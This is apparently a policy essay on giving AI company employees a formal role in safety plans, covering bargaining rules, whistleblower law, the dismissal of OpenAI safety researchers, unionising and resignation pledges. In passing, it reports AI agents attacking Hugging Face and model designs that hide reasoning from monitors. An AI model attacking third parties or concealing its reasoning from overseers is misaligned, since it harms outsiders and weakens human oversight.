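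The company may strengthen the plan by giving notice, but it needs a new signature to weaken it. If it is unclear whether a change strengthens or weakens the plan, the auditor decides within five working days. For example, replacing 72 hours of manual testing with 24 hours of automated testing might weaken the plan because the testing is shorter, or strengthen it because the testing covers more cases. In an emergency, the company may depart from the plan for up to seven days, but it must tell the representatives by the next day. For example, security staff might need a new model immediately during an attack on the company's network.

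### A dispute over when staff may use a model

The developer expects to finish a new model at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Managers want engineers to have it in their coding tools on Tuesday, so they propose cutting the test from 72 hours to 24. The representatives ask for a seven-day test, citing an earlier model whose worst behaviour appeared only in daily use. After 21 days of talks, the two sides have not agreed.

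| If talks fail | When engineers get the model | Effect on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's text prevails | Tuesday | Management can wait for the talks to end |
| An arbitrator decides | Friday, if the arbitrator chooses 96 hours | Both sides have to make a case that an outsider would accept |
| The old plan stays in force | Thursday | Either side has to offer something to change the 72 hours |

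The deadlock rule affects the talks from the beginning, because each side compares any offer with what it would get if the talks failed. If the employer's text prevails, management has no reason to accept a deal it likes less than that text. The representatives can publish their objections, but the outcome is close to consultation. Spanish law is stricter about equality plans. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Equality plans*, the Supreme Court made an exception when it accepted a plan that a company had adopted alone, after the unions had not replied within ten days.

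With an arbitrator, the two sides will probably settle near the ruling they expect. If both expect about 96 hours, each might accept a slightly worse number to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a hearing. An arbitrator who usually splits the difference encourages inflated demands, so the representatives might ask for two weeks in the hope of getting one. A statute could discourage this by making the arbitrator choose one of the two final offers unchanged. Representatives who asked for two weeks would then risk getting only 24 hours. But the arbitrator needs to understand AI testing and rule quickly. If the old plan applied in the meantime and the ruling took a month, the engineers would get this model on Thursday and the ruling would affect only the next one.

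Keeping the old plan in force favours whoever prefers it to the proposed change. No other number of hours would suit both sides better than the old plan's 72, since management wants fewer and the representatives want more. They could still agree by negotiating over more than the number of hours. For example, 30 engineers might get the model after 48 hours under close monitoring, and everyone else a week later. This would give management earlier use and the representatives the longer period of observation they had asked for.

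This rule also does the most to make promises hard to drop, but it preserves bad plans as well as good ones. If the old plan had required no test, the engineers would have the model on Monday. Representatives could also keep a test that no longer detects anything in place for years by refusing to replace it. The rule doesn't help with a first plan, because there is no earlier plan to keep in force. A statute could therefore send disputes about the first plan to an arbitrator and keep the existing text in force when later talks fail.

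### Bargaining over AI at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that provides health insurance and runs hospitals, has already negotiated about AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kaiser uses AI but does not develop frontier models, so the talks were mostly about patients, jobs and the monitoring of staff.

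Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the bargaining sessions for their study, *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had presented his ideas about worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began, and both could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers' praise for the agreement should therefore be discounted somewhat, although they are candid about what the talks failed to achieve.

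Seventeen union representatives and seventeen managers met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. Two facilitators helped them explain what they needed before they argued over wording. They heard from outside experts and Kaiser's head of AI. Managers often found the front-line workers' stories useful and sometimes surprising, perhaps because few managers present were closely involved in clinical work. This is modest evidence that workers know things management does not.

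The hardest dispute was over how early to involve workers. The unions wanted to take part from the start, when Kaiser decides which problem a new tool should solve. Managers replied that sometimes workers could not realistically be involved until the rollout was being planned. One warned that a contractual right to involvement "at inception" would cause many formal complaints, because nobody could say exactly when inception was. AI developers would also have trouble deciding when to involve workers. If representatives first hear of a model when it is ready for staff, they can argue about when staff should get it, but they will have missed every earlier decision.

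The unions suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees dealt with financial and confidential matters and needed specialist knowledge. When the unions asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, managers said that compiling one might not be feasible. A statutory right to specified documents would have settled the dispute over the list, and perhaps the one over the committees.

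The agreement the unions negotiated with Kaiser mainly gave them a right to be consulted. It created a task force of five union and five management members, which receives information about planned technology and makes recommendations but cannot block anything. More than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers will also suggest uses for AI. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits on how Kaiser uses AI.

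The negotiators approved the AI agreement in August 2025, but the talks about pay broke down. The unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser then abandoned national bargaining for separate talks with each local union. The AI agreement survived, and in March 2026 the parties agreed to attach it to every local contract. This supports negotiating safety separately from pay. But the separation was incomplete, because the pay dispute delayed the AI terms by about seven months. The parties then had another 120 days to set up the task force, and a developer could introduce several new models over the whole period.

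Kaiser's unions had advantages that AI staff mostly lack. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), finds that talks between employers and workers about AI work better when employers cannot easily escape their obligations by moving or outsourcing work, workers have support for acting collectively, and different groups of workers stand together. Kaiser cannot readily move its hospitals, and it has worked in partnership with its unions for 29 years. Its nurses, technicians and service staff bargained together and were able to strike. A frontier developer can move much of its work between offices and suppliers, and few of its staff belong to a union. Even with their advantages, Kaiser's unions obtained only an advisory task force, so AI workers would probably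 need a statute to win the right to sign a safety plan.

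## The case for employees reporting, organising and refusing work

Several writers close to the AI industry want employees to be protected when they report a danger and organised enough to refuse work together. They put these goals ahead of a right to sign safety plans. A role in safety planning is of little use to employees whose employer can dismiss them for exercising it, and employees who can stop the work may not need that role.

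### What the law protects

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several OpenAI staff signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators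 and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies will find this last request the hardest to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed.

Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signers because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct. The risks that worried the signers were not illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. A legislature can close this gap in two ways, both of which SB 53 uses. It can protect reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, and it can make safety plans binding, so that breaking one becomes illegal.

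The table compares SB 53 with the European rules and a bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The European rules come from the EU's general Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own provisions.

| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
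| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a specific danger, or a security weakness that could let others steal the technology |
| **To whom** | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer's own channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases, such as imminent danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate |
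| **Remedy for retaliation** | A lawsuit, with a possible injunction and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit, for reinstatement, back pay and damages |

To report a danger under SB 53, the engineer who sees colleagues using a new model 30 hours into a 72-hour test needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The missing 42 hours of testing will rarely meet the act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. To report a breach of the act, she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its plan. If her job is to build coding tools rather than manage risk, SB 53 may not cover her. She could then rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a breach of state law to a government agency or a manager.

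The European rules allow the widest range of reports, but national courts in Europe enforce them, so they may do little to protect an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

The federal whistleblower bill would protect contractors, whom California left out. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026 by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The whistleblower bill was still pending in November, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026). Jay Obernolte co-sponsors it in the House, although the outline of his FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower section.

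Employees can have legal protection when they report a safety problem and still see nothing done about it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported each month and share the reports with directors, but it does not require anyone to fix the problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI in which a group of House Democrats, citing the New York Times, recounted a warning that two employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

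Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 helps employees in such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

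### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both had argued internally against model designs that hide more of a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

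The dispute began with a leak on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that the staff found disappearing messages switched on in some of the researchers' Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

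OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, the company wrote of "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. It did not say what the breach was, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

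In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the leak and say that it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unreadable models. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says that the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

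The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so the reason for her dismissal remains unclear. But a company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees.

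On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. None of the three appears to have sued or filed a labour-board charge. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which no court has yet ruled on.

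SB 53 would probably not protect the Signal chats, because an outside safety group is not among the recipients it lists. The researchers' internal warnings would have a better chance of protection if a court accepted that they concerned a catastrophic risk. If the researchers showed that those warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce in court the evidence it has declined to publish.

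Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable if staff do not know which contacts the company allows. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's response so far has focused more on outside assessors than on staff. On 16 November it announced pilot projects with four outside organisations. Assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer who saw the early access could not use that channel in confidence. OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to other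 employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Organising without a planning law

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, a first at a frontier AI company. Pay was not the reason, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. One worker cited Google's negotiations with the Pentagon, and another said many colleagues felt complicit in Israel's war in Gaza because Google had given the Israeli military access to its AI.

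Less formal methods had a mixed record. In 2019 Google did not renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven after many employees objected, though Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google dismissed 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. More than 600 employees later asked its chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google still reached a deal that allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI.

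The DeepMind vote does not by itself oblige Google to negotiate. A British union needs the employer's agreement to be recognised, or an order from the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles recognition disputes. Such an order covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. DeepMind's staff could therefore win recognition and still have no right to bargain over military contracts or the testing of new models. Some have talked of "research strikes", which would put pressure on Google even without that right.

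Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that American AI staff could also organise without formal recognition. He thinks two or more employees could form an organisation and rely on the legal protection for concerted activity. Because skilled AI researchers are scarce, he expects a company to negotiate if a dozen of its best threaten to leave, even if the law doesn't require it to. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who want to organise.

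Alexander suggests starting with demands that concern both safety and working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers, staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' own jobs. He accepts that a strike over a danger only to the public might have no legal protection, but he doubts that a company would dismiss dozens of researchers it could not replace. He may be too confident, since OpenAI was willing to lose three experienced safety researchers at once, although losing dozens of the people who train its models would be a much bigger loss.

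Alexander's most original argument is that staff at rival companies could reduce competitive pressure by refusing the same work. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a less readable kind of model because Anthropic would otherwise build it, OpenAI's organised staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if asked to build it. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it. Alexander thinks that agreements between unions attract less scrutiny under competition law than agreements between companies, though he concedes that this example may be borderline legal. Such an agreement would not stop Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek from building the model.

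This is an advantage over the negotiated plan described earlier, which binds one company at a time. But staff at each company would have to know what the other was building, and companies guard that information. After the October dismissals, an OpenAI researcher might hesitate even to ask for it.

Alexander also thinks a staff organisation would help executives who want outsiders to believe their promises, because staff could investigate and protest if the company broke one. He gives the example of the pledges to admit embedded evaluators. The organisation could demand that the evaluators arrive by a fixed date with the promised access.

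### Joint pledges to resign

A simpler idea is for employees to agree in advance to resign together if the company crosses a stated line. Management can easily ignore one researcher who threatens to leave over a broken safety commitment, and if she stays after the first breach, her second threat is less believable. A shared pledge would combine many weak threats into one that management has to consider.

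All signers would need to accept the same text, because personal versions would give the company many different thresholds to dispute. A trusted third party could keep the names secret, tell the employer only how many people had signed, and decide whether the company had crossed the threshold. Signers could agree that the pledge would take effect only once enough people had joined, so that nobody risked resigning alone.

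An invented example shows when such a threat might work. Sixty researchers pledge to leave if the company skips its 72-hour test. Waiting for the test would cost the company $30 million, and replacing all sixty would cost $300 million, or $5 million each. The company should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of a full walkout is above 10%. If the researchers instead demand a six-month pause that would cost $2 billion, the company loses less money by refusing, even if it is certain they would all leave. A pledge of this size could be enough to protect a testing rule, but not to stop a race between companies.

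The pledge to resign is weakest when the company crosses the agreed line, because each signer then has strong reasons to stay. She might lose $3 million in unvested shares by leaving, and raising the number of resignations from 59 to 60 would hardly change the pressure on the company. Management knows that every signer is in the same position. Publishing the names of people who break the pledge might deter them from doing so, but many employees would then refuse to sign.

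The line is also hard to word. Few people will give up a fortune over a minor incident, but if only a disaster would cross the line, employees will act too late. Management can look for ways to do what it wants without technically crossing it.

### Scarcity, money and time

The best evidence that AI staff have power comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, partly over doubts about his candour. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. A few senior people had already resigned, but the letter put pressure on the board because hundreds more could still leave. The staff used this power on behalf of their chief executive, against directors who were trying to hold him to account. Collective power makes a company safer only if the employees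 want it to be safer, and the next section considers how many do.

Actual resignations have a weaker record. Eight OpenAI employees known for their concern about safety left in the first months of 2024, and at least one of them was fired. The two leaders of the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, were among those who resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other groups, and it had lost the employees most likely to object to its next decision.

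A well-timed departure can still influence people outside the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the public, so it is hard to say how much his resignation added. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to loud criticism partly because they fear that staff will conclude they work for "the bad guys". That fear would explain how one resignation could have such an effect, but a tenth would probably attract much less attention than the first.

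Many researchers cannot risk using their bargaining power. Those on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs and cannot quickly find another employer to sponsor them. A non-profit could offer to hire them, but it would need real work for them, perhaps for dozens of people at once. Companies can also pay unhappy staff to stay. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the founders' and staff's pay, and they stayed.

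Alexander and Lovely both believe that AI researchers have unusual leverage now and will lose it as AI takes over their work, which Alexander thinks could begin as early as next year. If they are right, staff should use that leverage to win a commitment that will last after they become replaceable. The company could drop a promise of good behaviour once it no longer needed them. A binding plan that management could not weaken without the consent of staff representatives would hold up better, although replaceable employees would have trouble defending even that.

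### A filed plan as a standard

A precise plan would help employees at each stage. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had to argue that a test was dangerous, and the executives could weigh that opinion against a deadline. If the company's filed plan had required live monitoring of every agent in a cybersecurity test, the employees could have reported a breach of California law, and the executives' answer about shipping on time would have been close to an admission of that breach.

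A plan could also set the threshold for a joint pledge to resign. Employees would not have to define unacceptable risk themselves, because the company would already have published a definition, and an outside auditor could judge whether the company had crossed the threshold. The pledge should cite the version of the plan filed on a particular date. Otherwise management could cut the plan's 72 hours to 24, and the employees who signed would no longer have grounds under the pledge to resign.

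Vague wording would remove most of these benefits. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI replied that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have made those safeguards necessary, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and suggested that the plan's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026). An engineer deciding whether to risk her job needs a clearer rule. Staff who help to write the plan could insist on one, because they know which phrases managers have argued about before.

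Under current law, employees could not enforce even a clear plan themselves. Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, and his office can act only on what it learns. In the November lawsuit, the office complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If an employee could point to a particular clause and a particular log, the state could demand something much more specific. Oldham's ballot initiative would let employees sue over a continuing breach.

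The plan could also set rules for the kind of contact that led to the OpenAI dismissals. SB 53 already requires plans to cover the use of outside assessors. A clause could name the staff who may speak to assessors, the messaging systems those staff may use and the information they must withhold. It could also require the company to give written reasons and hold a hearing before dismissing anyone over such contact. With such a clause, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal, and OpenAI would have had to tell him which rule he had broken.

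DeepMind's staff would gain less from a mandatory safety plan, because they organised mainly over military contracts and the state laws require plans only for catastrophic risks. A company could follow its plan and still sell its models to an army that its employees do not trust.

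## The case against a formal role for AI staff

Giving staff a say over a safety plan makes the plan stricter only if staff want more caution than their managers do, which sceptics doubt. Sceptics also worry about leaks and delay, and many would rather give the power to a public authority.

### Shares and membership

AI staff own part of the companies that a safety plan has to restrain. They lose money directly when the plan causes delays, while nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company. This objection applies even if staff are not greedy or reckless.

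Suppose a developer's 4,000 employees each hold shares worth $4 million, and releasing a model a month later would lower the share price by 1%. Each employee loses $40,000, and together they lose $160 million. The delay also removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people, so on average it saves 100 lives. At $10 million a life, the public gains $1 billion, and the delay is worthwhile. But an employee's own chance of dying falls by only about one in 80 million, which is worth 13 cents to her at the same valuation. She would vote for the delay only out of concern for other people.

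Some staff do act on that concern. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk OpenAI equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. But lawmakers can't assume that employees will elect people like him.

Staff can favour speed out of conviction as well as for money. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", Fortune (2026) reported. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This is one man's impression of thousands of people, but if he is right, Anthropic's staff representatives could understand a danger and still vote to accept it.

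A union adds another difficulty, because its duty is to its members, and the people who would die in a pandemic have no vote in it. It might accept less testing time in return for job guarantees, or lobby against a safety law that would reduce its members' work, much as a miners' union may oppose limits on coal. A few researchers may not even share the public's interest in keeping humans in charge. Qureshi, summarising a writer's off-the-record interviews at frontier developers, describes a small group who are indifferent to a future run by AIs instead of humans, or would prefer one.

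### Secrets and speed

Test questions lose their value if they leak, because a developer could train a model to pass them. A description of security systems would help a thief. Everyone who reads documents containing either is one more person to bribe, hack or threaten. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The companies would probably object to representatives for the same reason, and although that argument serves their interests, it could still be correct.

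Giving representatives access to a document adds less risk of a leak when many people can already read it. The design described earlier had nine representatives, two technical advisers and a lawyer. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 employees already read the document, the twelve extra readers raise the chance of a leak from 87% to 88%. If only ten people read it, the chance doubles from about 10% to 20%. Representatives could therefore read test results and incident records at little extra risk, while the company might show its most closely held security documents to only one of them.

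A legal duty of secrecy would reduce the risk further, but a vague duty could silence the representatives. After OpenAI's October dismissals, they might fear that management would treat any awkward disclosure as a leak. The law should therefore list the documents the duty covers.

The objection about speed has become stronger during 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads its rivals by three months, 21 days of talks equal nearly a quarter of that lead. The technology may also change before the talks end. If the newest models now work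 unattended for days, a clause about coding tools could be irrelevant by the time both sides sign it.

But talks slow a company down only if it has to wait for the outcome. Under standing rules, it can release a model on the existing terms while the two sides discuss new ones. Anthropic has also chosen comparable delays, such as waiting 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Management can end that wait when it likes, but it could not do so if the wait had been negotiated. The objection about delay is strongest when something unforeseen makes the existing terms wrong and the representatives need weeks to understand why.

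### A public authority instead

Someone who accepts all four objections can still want an outsider to have the power to overrule the developer. A public authority answers to everyone at risk, and its officials do not have to own shares in the companies they oversee.

Amodei proposed much of this in an essay on 30 November. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. He also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Scripps News reports that the risk assessments he proposes would also cover models that developers use only internally.

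An authority with these powers would replace the 72-hour clause with a licence. Before employees could use a new model widely, the developer would have to submit evidence that the model met published conditions. The authority's testers would then examine the model for as long as they needed. If the evidence was inconclusive, the model would stay restricted, because the developer would bear the burden of proof. The developer's staff could advise the testers but would have no vote. The same conditions would apply to every developer in the country.

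Public authorities can be slow too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*. Public authorities also depend on politicians who take the danger seriously. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development, but Congress has not passed it.

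The American government has already held back AI models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. The government can therefore stop a release quickly, but companies and the public cannot predict when it will do so because it has published no criteria.

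An authority would also need to know what happens inside the company between its visits. Elected staff could have a right to brief the authority's testers in private, but the plan would not need their approval. That would use what staff know without asking shareholders to decide how much risk the public should bear. It would disappoint supporters who think workers are entitled to share in the decision.

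### The letter for Sam Altman

The November 2023 letter in which OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return is the episode most damaging to the case for staff power. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft if the directors refused. Around 500 employees signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

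But employees were not voting on safety. The letter complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman and said they were not competent to oversee the company, according to a copy of a press report, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Employees could sign because they were loyal, because they feared for their jobs and shares, or because nobody had explained the dismissal to them. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he was a director and others blamed him for organising the dismissal. Once more than 700 colleagues had signed, the remaining few dozen probably knew that people would notice if they didn't.

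Refusing to sign is also hard to interpret. Transformer noted that four employees known for their concern about safety, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, appeared not to have signed. Leike had nevertheless called on the board to resign, so he evidently thought that someone could care a great deal about safety and still want the directors gone.

The letter is also out of date. OpenAI had about 10,500 staff by July 2026, judging by LinkedIn profiles. Even if every signer had stayed, they would now make up only 7% of the workforce.

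### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some news coverage missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

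The list had 1,134 names at launch, according to a copy saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Andrew Trask compared an early count with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Trask's figures.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
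|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough because the signers from Google include at least one person from its cloud business, while a headcount of about 10,000 is far too small to cover all of Google.

The letter supporting Altman went round a small company in a crisis that threatened everyone's job, while the 2026 statement on pacing was easy to ignore. The gap between their signing rates, 97% and 4%, therefore does not show that AI staff care more about their chief executive than about safety. Someone who did not sign in 2026 may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it, or worried about her career. That last worry was common even among signers, since 267 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list withheld their names. The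 count is consistent with any level of support from 4% to 100%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were not dissenting by signing it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which may partly explain why the company's share is three times OpenAI's.

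The signers disagreed about what should follow. At OpenAI, Leo Gao wrote that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown, Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary, and Vie McCoy opposed stopping altogether. thezvi thinks the careful wording allowed people with such different views to sign. If those three sat on a safety committee, they might well vote differently on the 72-hour test.

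The statement also called for government action and did not mention giving staff a vote. It therefore supports the case for a public authority more directly than the case for workers' representatives.

### Share sales, interviews and surveys

Current and former employees sold almost $7 billion of shares back to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*. That would be roughly $670,000 for each of the company's staff on LinkedIn. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put earlier sales by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion.

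These sums show that many AI staff have a lot of money at stake, but not how staff would vote. An average doesn't show the difference between an early researcher and a recent recruit in customer support, and some of the money went to former employees. Selling shares can also make people more independent. An engineer who has sold $2 million of shares loses less from a delay than a colleague whose wealth is all in shares, and can more easily afford to resign.

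Caution does not always lower the share price, either. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay in training its next model. A single day's trading cannot establish that the delay caused the rise, but it gives some reason to doubt that shareholders always gain from speed. Shareholders also have reason to fear a disaster that would bankrupt the company. However, they can lose only the value of their shares, while the harm to the public could be far larger.

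Interviews give a better idea of what staff think. In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders wanted to halt the training of new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a broader tension between worried workers and managers intent on keeping their competitive position. Two years earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar fears, drawing on a report that the US government commissioned. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so such accounts cannot show how many staff share the worry.

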